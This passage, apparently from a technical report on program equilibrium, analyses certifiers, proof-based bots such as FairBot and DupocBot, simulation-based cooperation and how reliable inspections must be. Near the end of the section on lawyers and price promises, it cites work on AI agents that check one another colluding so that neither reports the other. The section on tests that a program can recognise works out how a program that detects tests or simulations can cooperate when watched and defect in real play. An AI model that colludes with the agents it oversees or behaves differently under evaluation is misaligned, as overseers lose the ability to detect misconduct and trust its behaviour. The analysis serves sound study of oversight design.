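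A third party can help with even less power. Tennenholtz describes one that can't act for anybody and can only make promises of payment that the players believe. In his example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they choose the same service, each gets half as much. The third party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now does best by choosing the fast service, and agent 2 by choosing the slow one. They therefore choose different services, and the third party pays nothing.

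A third party that promises payments could not get mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma for free. Tennenholtz reports that promises can bring about an outcome for free only if it is already a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is not one. To make cooperation the better action with the payoffs used here, the third party would have to promise each cooperator slightly more than 1, and then pay both. It would spend just over 2 to raise the players' combined payoff from 0 to 4, not counting the payments. A certifier whose promise is true only has to do the work of checking.

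### Lawyers and price promises

The certified device can be a person instead of a computer program. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce settlement with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer. If lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and two flexible lawyers reach a cooperative settlement.

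Here the lawyers' reputations replace the certifier. A flexible lawyer's type specifies what the lawyer will do against every opponent, so nobody needs to see how the lawyer thinks. The rest of the guarantee must still hold, because otherwise a client could get 3 by secretly ordering a flexible lawyer to be aggressive, or by dismissing the lawyer once the other side has conceded.

In their other example, two shops place advertisements in Friday's newspaper for a weekend sale. Each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price, such as "we will match it". Kalai and colleagues have the newspaper, or some other legal entity, check that every pair of advertisements leads to definite prices. It would have to refuse "we will undercut any competitor's price by $50", because if both shops printed this, each would have to charge $50 less than the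 other. This check corresponds to the rule that every program must produce an action. Making a shop honour its advertisement at the till is a separate job for an enforcer such as a court.

Shops have good reason to want this service. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them nothing, and 100 customers will each pay up to $500 for it. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or divide equally if the prices are the same. If both shops charge $500, each takes $25,000. Without a matching promise, a shop that cut its price to $400 would attract every customer and take $40,000. If the other shop has promised to match, its price drops to $400 too, and the first shop takes only $20,000. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such promises make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all the sellers.

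Customers pay for this, because without the promises the shops would keep undercutting each other and the price would fall towards the item's cost, which is zero. A guarantee that lets two players cooperate can therefore harm people outside the game, and a newspaper that cared about its readers might decline to provide it. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents whose task is to check one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other, mutual cooperation means that neither does, and the check fails. They therefore treat what programs can learn about each other as something a designer may want to limit.

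### Whose code needs a certificate?

When both players move at the same time, a certificate for Column alone achieves nothing. Row can still run DefectBot unnoticed, and Column's best response is then to defect too. Column therefore has no reason to pay for the certificate.

Now let Row move first, in plain view, and let Column's certified program respond to Row's action. Row can read the program before moving. If each response is a definite action, Column has four programs to choose from:

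| Column's certified program | Row's best move | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **copies Row's action** | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| **always defects** | defect | 0 | 0 |
| **always cooperates** | defect | 3 | −1 |
| **does the opposite of Row** | defect | 3 | −1 |

Column does best by choosing the program that copies Row's move, so both players cooperate. Row needs no certificate, because Column's program responds to what Row has done. Hume's two farmers could have used this arrangement, since the second farmer couldn't assure the first that he would return the help.

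The certificate has to cover the second mover, Column. If it covers only Row, Column will defect after seeing Row cooperate, so Row defects from the start. Row must also be able to read Column's program before moving. Otherwise Column could switch from copying Row to always defecting without changing what Row does, and get a payoff of 3.

If Column may submit a program that randomises, one certificate still produces cooperation, but on worse terms for Row. Column can submit a program that defects if Row defects and cooperates with probability just above one third if Row cooperates. Row then averages slightly more than 0 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting, so Row cooperates, and Column averages almost 2.67.

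Arieli and colleagues tell a version of this story in which two coalition parties vote on two laws, one after the other. Each party strongly wants one law and slightly prefers that the other fail. Without commitments, both laws fail and each party gets a payoff of 1. If the second party commits to supporting the law the first party wants, provided the first party has already supported the other law, both laws pass and each party gets 3.

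They also prove that an enforcer can help even if it doesn't know the payoffs. For each possible decision in the game, the enforcer asks the player who would make it whether they want to commit to an action. It asks about a decision only after it has asked about all those that could follow. This procedure leads to an efficient result in every two-player game where players move in turn, see each other's moves and are never indifferent between outcomes unless both are. It doesn't always work for larger groups. In one four-player game structure, every order of asking gives an inefficient result under some payoffs, and the authors leave the three-player case open.

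### What a false certificate is worth

So far the third party has had no interests of its own. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot's text, and Row offers the certifier a bribe of *b* to overlook the fact that Row will run DefectBot. If the certifier may receive such offers from either side, Row's payoffs are:

| Row | Column is honest | Column bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **is honest** | 2 | −1 |
| **bribes** | 3 − *b* | −*b* |

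Buying a false certificate at price *b* changes Row's payoff by 1 − *b*, whatever Column does. If *b* is below 1, bribery therefore dominates honesty, and the choice of whether to bribe is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players bribe and defect, and each ends up with −*b*, which is worse than if nobody had offered certificates.

Column has more at stake than Row. A false certificate for Row takes Column from 2 to −1, so Column would pay up to 3 to prevent it, if Column knew about the offer. A corrupt certifier can therefore extort money from an honest player. Before submitting a program, Column would pay at most 2 for a true certificate, since DefectBot guarantees 0. Once Column can no longer withdraw CliqueBot, the certifier can ask for up to 3.

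Mediators and executors are open to the same bribe. A mediator who represents both players could cooperate for Column and defect for Row, giving Row the same extra 1. A third party that promises to pay the players might instead be tempted to break its promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could save just over 2 by not paying once both players have cooperated.

Future business can keep a certifier honest, because a defection between two players who both disclosed CliqueBot shows that the certifier failed. Suppose the certifier charges each player 0.1 per match, loses all its customers after one such failure, and otherwise has another match with probability *p*. Its expected future fees are 0.2*p* / (1 − *p*), which is at least 1, enough to match a bribe of 1 from one player, if *p* is at least 5/6. To match bribes of 1 from both players, *p* must be at least 10/11. If the fee is 1 per player,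 *p* only has to be at least 1/2 to match both bribes, but the players keep only half of what they gain by cooperating. The threat of losing customers is much weaker with UnequalBot, because one defection by player 1 doesn't show that the certifier failed.

The players could also require certificates from several independent certifiers. Row would then have to bribe all of them out of the same gain of 1, so with four certifiers the average bribe could be at most a quarter. But any one of the four could also stop two honest players from cooperating by refusing to sign, and could ask for money to sign.

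## How much of the code must a player be able to read?

A certifier has to vouch for whatever information the players' programs need about each other. CliqueBot's move depends on whether the two programs' texts are identical. Other programs can work with less information or a different kind, and some of them cooperate with opponents that CliqueBot would defect against.

### Exact copies

CliqueBot's move depends only on whether the two programs' texts match, so the players don't need to show each other any code. A trusted checker could compare the files and report "same" or "different" for each program to act on. The checker has to compare the whole files, since a difference in any line could change how a program behaves.

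But many differences, like Howard's added spaces, don't affect behaviour, which is why exact matching is fragile. If Column's editor adds a blank line to its copy of CliqueBot, each player gets 0 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other.

A programmer could try to widen the clique by listing several acceptable texts. But listing the original CliqueBot would be pointless, because it would defect against the new, longer program. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programmer would have to work out in advance which programs cooperate in return, and list only those.

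Another approach compares what the programs do instead of how they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, consider the rule "cooperate if the opponent's program behaves as mine does", under which added spaces would not matter. But no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. They therefore use model checking, which tests whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. Their strategies are decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other players do, even later in the game. An outcome is "coherent" if it satisfies every condition that led to it.

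Barasz and colleagues object that many cases have several coherent outcomes or none, so the method doesn't always determine what a program should do. Rubinstein had found the same problem with "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does".

### A shared opening passage

The program at the centre of the 2009 argument, PREFIX, requires only the beginning of the two texts to match. In outline:

```
# shared passage begins
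main(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text begins with shared_passage:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return anything_else(opponent_text)
# shared passage ends

anything_else(opponent_text):
    return Defect        # authors may write something different here
```

The program reconstructs the shared passage with the same technique that CliqueBot uses to reproduce its own text. Any two programs that open with this passage cooperate, no matter how much the rest of their code differs.

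Whether Row benefits from including the passage depends on Column's `anything_else`, the part that can vary. If it always defects, Row gets 2 with the passage and at most 0 without it, so two such programs are in equilibrium. If it always cooperates, Row does better by omitting the passage and defecting, which gives a payoff of 3. Cousin_it first claimed that adding the passage had no downside, but withdrew the claim when a reader pointed this out.

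One participant suggested a trusted algorithm that would reveal only whether the opponent's program contains the passage. The programs need no other information to cooperate, so Row could keep the rest of its code secret, including how it treats players without the passage. But this check doesn't assure the players that their opponent would punish them for leaving the passage out. If they want that assurance too, they can move the instruction to defect against programs without the passage into the passage itself.

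The checker also has to verify that the passage controls what the program does. Another participant proposed cheating with an instruction that makes the compiler replace "cooperate" with "defect". Putting this instruction at the top of the file would not fool the opponent, because the program would no longer begin with the passage. In some languages, though, a cheat could go at the bottom. In Python, for example, a later function definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so Row could include the whole passage and then define a second `main` that always defects.

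An extra comment within the passage would still break PREFIX's match. Authors who can't talk beforehand also need a way to choose the same passage. Cousin_it suggested using the alphabetically first passage that would work.

### Proofs that the opponent cooperates

FairBot doesn't require any of the text to match. Vladimir Slepnev devised it in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it with his proof.

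```
FairBot(opponent_text):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because numbers can encode text. If the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove, and defects against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

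The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot plays against a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Such a proof seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, so one might expect both programs to find no proof and defect.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Löb's theorem holds that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's definition, if a proof of P exists, FairBot cooperates, so P is true. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate.

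The standard proof of Löb's theorem shows how a finite argument avoids the endless chain. Just as a program can contain a description of itself, the system has a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, so is the statement that L is provable. Together these two yield a proof of P. So □L → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Combining this with step 1 gives □L → P.
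3. But □L → P is what L states, so the system has just proved L.
4. Since the system has proved L, it can also prove □L. By step 2, P follows.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that two FairBots cooperate even if they are not identical. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B "the second cooperates". By definition, □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then yields a proof of "A and B". The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

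FairBot as described isn't an ordinary program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols, so it always stops. For two DupocBots to cooperate, the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees must be short enough for them to find. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell then showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The pair is an equilibrium because DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return, so no opponent can get more than 2 from it.

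Such a search would take far too long in practice. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and a useful proof would be longer than that. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what the programs do instead of running them.

The result also depends on which action is the default. CupodBot is DupocBot with the actions exchanged, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. By the same argument, for large *k* two CupodBots each find a proof that the other defects, so both defect and get 0.

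Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answered the question with a short argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

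### What the Lean formalisation adds

Critch, Dennis and Russell didn't fully specify their proof system, and assumed only that it met certain efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues specified one completely and wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. They believe this is the first such treatment of programs with limited proof searches. They confirmed that two DupocBots cooperate, settled several open problems and refuted one of the earlier paper's examples.

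AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks all the proofs, so this doesn't make them less reliable, but human readers still have to judge whether the ten definitions underlying the work describe the intended game.

The formalisation also identifies cases that nobody can yet decide. In one, DupocBot plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove within *k* symbols that the program cooperates. But the program cooperates only because its own search, which has the same length limit, fails, and proving that failure can take more than *k* symbols.

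Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding the proof would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system. So the program defects, but no proof within the limit shows it. For DupocBot, showing that the proof fits within the limit would settle an open question in logic about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. DupocBot's payoff is therefore either 2 or 3, but no one can currently say which, even with both complete source codes.

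### What a proof-based program has to know

DupocBot's move depends only on what it can prove from its opponent's source code. One participant in the 2009 argument suggested that a player could disclose a small formal model of its program instead of the source code. The certifier would then have to guarantee that the running program fits the model. This could help with large programs, but Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of something like a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

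Some programs need more information about an opponent than how it will treat them. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They give the joking example of a person with a cold, who can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not making the person sicker, but nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

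Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. PrudentBot has to check how the opponent treats a third program because CooperateBot and FairBot would both cooperate with PrudentBot. The researchers prove that no program in their framework can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent treats it. So a certificate stating "this program will cooperate with yours" would be enough for FairBot but not for PrudentBot.

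The second proof also requires a stronger system than the first. A program like FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. Peano arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails without an extra axiom that its other axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would prove everything. PrudentBot therefore adds this axiom for the second test.

### Running the opponent's program

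A player can also predict a program by running it, although two imitators that always do so never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program sometimes cooperate without running anything:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_text):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return the result of running opponent_text on my_own_text
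```

When two of these programs meet, Row's program either cooperates immediately or runs Column's, which either cooperates immediately or runs Row's again. Eventually one of them cooperates without running the other. Each earlier call copies that result, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

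Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so the average number of calls is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, it takes ten program calls on average to determine each player's action. About one chain in 200 lasts more than 50 calls, so a third party that limits running time has to set the limit well above the average.

A larger ε makes the chain shorter but also makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose Column submits GroundedFairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with probability *x*. Column cooperates with probability *y* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and Row's average payoff is

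3*y* − *x* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*.

If ε is below 2/3, Row's average payoff rises with *x*, so Row does best by always cooperating and gets 2. If ε is above 2/3, Row does best by always defecting and gets 3ε. At exactly 2/3, Row gets 2 whatever it does. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. With ε at 0.1, a player who always defects averages only 0.3.

GroundedFairBot would work equally well if it could run the opponent's program but not read it, so the opponent could be a neural network that nobody can interpret. The original post by cousin_it already described a tournament with a perfect simulator and no access to source code.

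The simulation does have to be faithful, because the calculation assumes that Row's program cooperates as often in Column's simulation as in the real game. If the program can tell the two apart, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Column then always cooperates, and Row gets 3. A certifier has to guarantee that the copy Column runs is the program that will act for Row, and that nothing in the simulation, such as the clock or the form of the input, lets the program detect that it is being simulated.

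### Shared randomness

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each call then produces 1.8 new calls on average, and this report calculates that the process has only a one in nine chance of stopping.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it takes its opening action. Otherwise, it runs every program, itself included, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the sequence. Those programs get a smaller count, so the simulations can't continue forever. In effect, the programs play a repeated game in their simulations, and no program can determine whether its own round is the last. If they store results instead of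 recomputing them, the average running time is finite. These programs can reach every payoff in the folk theorem that gives each player strictly more than the minimax payoff.

Without shared randomness they can't, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example of three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Pirates 2 and 3 can therefore punish pirate 1, but only if both hire a lawyer.

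Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that uses a single random number to defect with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it, each with its own random numbers. Running it repeatedly doesn't reveal the 3/4, because pirate 1's program can use a number that stays the same in all the simulations one program runs. Each of the other programs therefore gets the same result every time, either defection or cooperation. Both get defection, and hire lawyers, only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by taking gold themselves, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

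Cooper and colleagues prove that even simulation-based programs of a more general kind can't achieve the full folk theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes they can achieve is an open question. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, the limitation disappears except for payoffs exactly at the minimax level, because it doesn't matter whether punishments coincide with each other or with the defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, as the formula 3*y* − *x* shows, so two players don't need a trusted source of shared random numbers to cooperate in it.

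### Which programs cooperate with each other?

Players who want to cooperate may choose different methods, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that they can still cooperate. The table gives Row's average payoffs when ε is 0.1, assuming that proof searches are long enough to find any required proof.

| Row submits | Cooperate-Bot | Defect-Bot | Clique-Bot | Dupoc-Bot | Prudent-Bot | Grounded-FairBot |
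|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **GroundedFairBot** | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

DupocBot, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another, and any two of them are in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

DupocBot can cooperate with GroundedFairBot because playing against GroundedFairBot is much like playing against a copy. If DupocBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, either by copying DupocBot's move or by cooperating outright. DupocBot cooperates if GroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable. So if GroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable, GroundedFairBot cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its cooperation is provable.

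PrudentBot's original test requires that an opponent be certain to defect against DefectBot. GroundedFairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time, so the PrudentBot in the table accepts any opponent that defects against DefectBot at least 90% of the time. Without this change, PrudentBot would defect against GroundedFairBot and average only 0.3. How PrudentBot behaves when its proof searches have a limited length is partly an open problem.

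PREFIX's author can also write DupocBot's rule into `anything_else`, so that the program cooperates with every program that contains the passage and with any other program whose cooperation it can prove.

### Keeping private information from those who don't reciprocate

Players may not want others to read all their code, because it can contain private information. In the earlier example where only player 2 knows whether cooperating costs 1 or 4, a line such as `my_cost = 4` would reveal the cost to anyone who reads the program.

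Adding numbers to DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of the two countries shows what conditional disclosure can be worth. Let the territory be worth 1 and let a war reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A weak country 2 therefore accepts any share of at least 0.2, and a strong one accepts any share of at least 0.6. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 2/3, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 rejects that offer, goes to war and gets 0.6 on average.

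If country 2 is strong, unconditional inspections would get it an offer of only 0.6, which is no better than war, and would expose its weak point. But suppose it reveals its information only to a device that commits country 1 to sparing the weak point and offering 0.7 to a strong army. Country 2 then gets 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would average in a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's program to implement this arrangement. Their program decides whether to reveal its owner's information to each opponent and which action to take. Normally, it reveals the information only if a simulation shows that the opponent would reveal its own in return and act as agreed. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε they reveal their information and cooperate without running the simulation. A shared random source makes them do this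 at the same time.

This makes the program slightly exploitable, because an opponent may receive the information or the cooperation without reciprocating. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the game's highest payoff by submitting a different program. This limit is about 23% of the highest payoff if ε is 0.1, and about 2% if ε is 0.01.

The program can withhold information only if the opponent can't read it in the source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module and disclosing only the code that makes the decisions. A certifier would then have to guarantee that the hidden module only supplies information and can't change the action.

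DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose that AI agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code, but they could only report outside the box what each agent's program chooses to do and reveal. If a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's program had withheld, the box would delete its contents. They stress that this requires no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions. The agents must still be able to trust that the box keeps their secrets and that each copy matches the program that will act outside.

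## How reliable must the guarantee be?

The guarantees so far have been either perfect or absent, but real certifiers miss some cheats and wrongly flag some honest players. The players' payoffs determine how many mistakes they can tolerate. Thresholds below without a citation are this report's own calculations.

### Catching a swap before play

Suppose both players disclose CliqueBot, and an inspector compares each disclosed text with the program that is about to run. If Row has swapped in DefectBot, the inspector notices with probability *q* and warns Column's program, which then defects. (CliqueBot needs a small change for this. It now cooperates only if the texts match and no warning has arrived.) The swap earns Row 3 if the inspector misses it and 0 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − *q*). Honesty earns 2, so Row has no reason to cheat if

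3(1 − *q*) ≤ 2, that is, if *q* ≥ 1/3.

An inspector who misses two swaps out of three is therefore good enough. For other payoffs, let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. The condition becomes

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The payoff for cooperating alone doesn't appear, because Row never gets it against an honest opponent. If *T* were 10 instead of 3, the inspector would have to catch four swaps out of five.

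Unequal agreements need a more reliable inspector. With UnequalBot, player 1 averages 2.5 and can get 3 by cheating undetected, so *q* must be at least 1/6 to deter player 1. Player 2 averages 0.5 and can get 1.5, so *q* must be at least 2/3 to deter player 2. In the extreme agreement where player 1 cooperates one third of the time, player 2 averages 0 by being honest, so only a perfect inspector (*q* = 1) can deter player 2.

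Inspectors also make the opposite mistake. Let *f* be the probability that the inspector wrongly flags an honest player. Each program defects if the inspector has flagged its opponent, so two honest players each cooperate with probability 1 − *f* and average 2(1 − *f*). A cheat still averages 3(1 − *q*). Honesty is at least as good if

*q* ≥ (1 + 2*f*) / 3.

If the inspection wrongly flags one honest player in ten, *q* must be at least 0.4. If it wrongly flags one in two, *q* must be at least 2/3. Cheats may pass the inspection at most two thirds as often as honest players do. An inspector who flags cheats and honest players at the same rate does not meet this requirement, even if nearly everybody is flagged.

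The threshold is the same if a single flag makes both programs defect, but honest players then earn less. They average 2(1 − *f*)², which is 1.62 when *f* is 0.1, compared with 1.8 if only the unflagged player's program defects. A lone cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so the two average 1 each, compared with 0 when both defect.

In all these cases, Row stays honest because Column's response depends on the program that Row actually runs. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1, and Column's cooperation raises it by 3. Switching from certain cooperation to defection is unattractive to Row if it lowers the probability that Column cooperates by at least 1/3. If an inspector reads only the disclosed text, Row's switch doesn't affect that probability, and the players are still in the uncertified game.

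### Catching it afterwards

An auditor might discover the swap only after both programs have acted. By then Column has already cooperated, so the auditor can deter Row only with a penalty. If the auditor discovers a swap with probability *h* and imposes a fine *F*, cheating averages 3 − *hF*, and Row stays honest if

*hF* ≥ 1.

A fine of 5 is enough if the auditor catches one swap in five. If Row can pay at most 2, the auditor has to catch half the swaps.

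A fine changes the payoffs, as the court does in "PD+I". An inspection before play keeps the payoffs the same but changes what Column's program does. It also protects Column, who gets 0 if the inspector catches Row before play but −1 if an auditor catches Row afterwards. In the second case, Column would need compensation of 3 to be as well off as with an honest opponent.

The two methods can be combined. If an inspector catches a swap with probability *q* before play, and an auditor may fine Row only for swaps the inspector missed, the condition is (1 − *q*)(3 − *hF*) ≤ 2. An inspector who catches one swap in five is not enough alone, but is enough when combined with an expected fine of 0.5, half of what the auditor would need alone.

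### Tests that a program can recognise

An inspector who can't read a program may still be able to run it. Suppose the inspector gives Row's program one trial match before the real one and warns Column if the program defects. If the program can't tell the trial from the real match, it has to treat them alike. A program that defects with probability *x* in each match passes the trial with probability 1 − *x*, and Row averages

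3(1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) = 2(1 − *x*).

Row does best with *x* = 0, so a single trial is enough.

But Duclaux and colleagues warn that tests deter nobody if the program can tell them from real play. Suppose Row's program recognises a test with probability *w* and cooperates only when it does. It then passes with probability *w*, and by the same calculation Row averages 3*w*, so cheating pays if *w* is above 2/3.

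More trials help if the program has an independent chance *w* of recognising each one. Row then averages 3*wⁿ* after *n* trials. Four trials are enough to make cheating unprofitable if *w* is 0.9, and 41 are enough if *w* is 0.99, but no number is enough if the program always recognises them. If every trial shares the same telltale sign, a program that recognises one will recognise them all, so further trials don't help.

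Random inspections raise the same issue. An inspector who never makes mistakes needs to inspect only one player in three, but Row must not know in advance whether it will be inspected.

### Gauthier's translucent people

Gauthier had to consider imperfect detection because his players were people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody thinks humans are fully transparent, but people predict each other well enough to suggest that they are at least "translucent". Firms and countries that must deliberate in public may be more transparent than individuals.

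In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier worked out when it pays a translucent person to be a constrained maximizer. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest defect whenever it pays. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. A defector fools a constrained maximizer into cooperating with probability *e*. In all other cases both players defect. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximizer averages 2*rm* − (1 − *r*)*e*, and a defector averages 3*re*. Constrained maximizers therefore do better if

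*m* / *e* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

For general payoffs, the right-hand side is (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + (1 − *r*)(*P* − *S*)/(*r*(*R* − *P*)), where *S* is the payoff for cooperating alone.

If almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, a constrained maximizer's chance of cooperating when it meets another must be at least one and a half times its chance of being exploited when it meets a defector. This is the same as the false-alarm threshold, with 1 − *f* in place of *m* and 1 − *q* in place of *e*. The ratio rises to 2 if half the population are constrained maximizers, and to 6 if only a tenth are. A certifier can therefore be good enough to keep an honest population honest but much too weak to make a dishonest one reform. For example, an inspector who never flags honest players needs to catch only one cheat in three when almost everyone else is honest, but five in six when nine tenths of the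 others cheat.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this model by allowing for accidental exploitation and discussing what values the probabilities can take. He then argued that the reasoning works only for a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers who aren't rational actors themselves. This objection is serious for Gauthier, who wanted to show that rational people would all choose to be constrained maximizers. It is weaker against program games, because submitted programs are rule-followers and an equilibrium requires only that no owner gains by changing only their own program. But the owners still choose strategically, and if all of them choose DefectBot, none has a reason to switch.

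### Explaining away a bad report

The false-alarm threshold assumes that Column's program defects whenever the inspector flags Row. A person in Column's position might reason that Row had nothing to gain by cheating, so the flag must be a mistake. Such reasoning can destroy a commitment. Economists usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

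The earlier arrangement in which only Column has a certificate shows why. Column submits a program that either copies Row's action or always defects, and Row reads the program before moving. Suppose Row misreads which program it is with probability ε. If Column always submitted the copying program in equilibrium, Row would know this and treat any sign of the defecting program as a misreading, so Row would cooperate whatever it saw. But then Column could submit the defecting program and get 3. This holds however small ε is, so without randomisation the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection.

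Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, points out that Bagwell noted an exception. If misreadings are rare enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the first mover randomises but almost always makes the committed move. In the example here, this equilibrium exists when ε, the chance of a misreading, is below 0.4. Column submits the copying program with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Row always cooperates when it reads the copying program, and cooperates with probability (2 − 5ε)/(3 − 5ε) when it reads the defecting one. If ε is 0.1, Column copies 82% of the time, Row cooperates 60% of the time when it reads the defecting program, and Column's average payoff is 1.92. If ε is 0.01, Column copies 98% of the time and its average payoff is about 1.99.

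van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, made this the basis of their reply. They showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation, that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small, and they argued that players should be expected to choose it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the question to more players. Particular equilibria may not survive even tiny amounts of noise, but in almost all games at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the noisy one. The exceptions are games with special payoffs, such as exact ties.

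These replies preserve the commitment when the noise is small. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that when followers have only a limited number of observations, the commitment that would be best under perfect observation can be far from optimal. In one of its games the leader's advantage disappears, while in another, limited observation can only help the leader.

Column's most profitable randomising program has this weakness. It returns Row's cooperation with probability 0.34, and Column averages 2.66 under perfect observation. Suppose Row watches nine trial runs and cooperates only if the program returned cooperation in at least four. The program then passes about 37% of the time, and Column averages 0.97. A program that returns cooperation with probability 0.6 passes the same test 90% of the time and averages 2.16.

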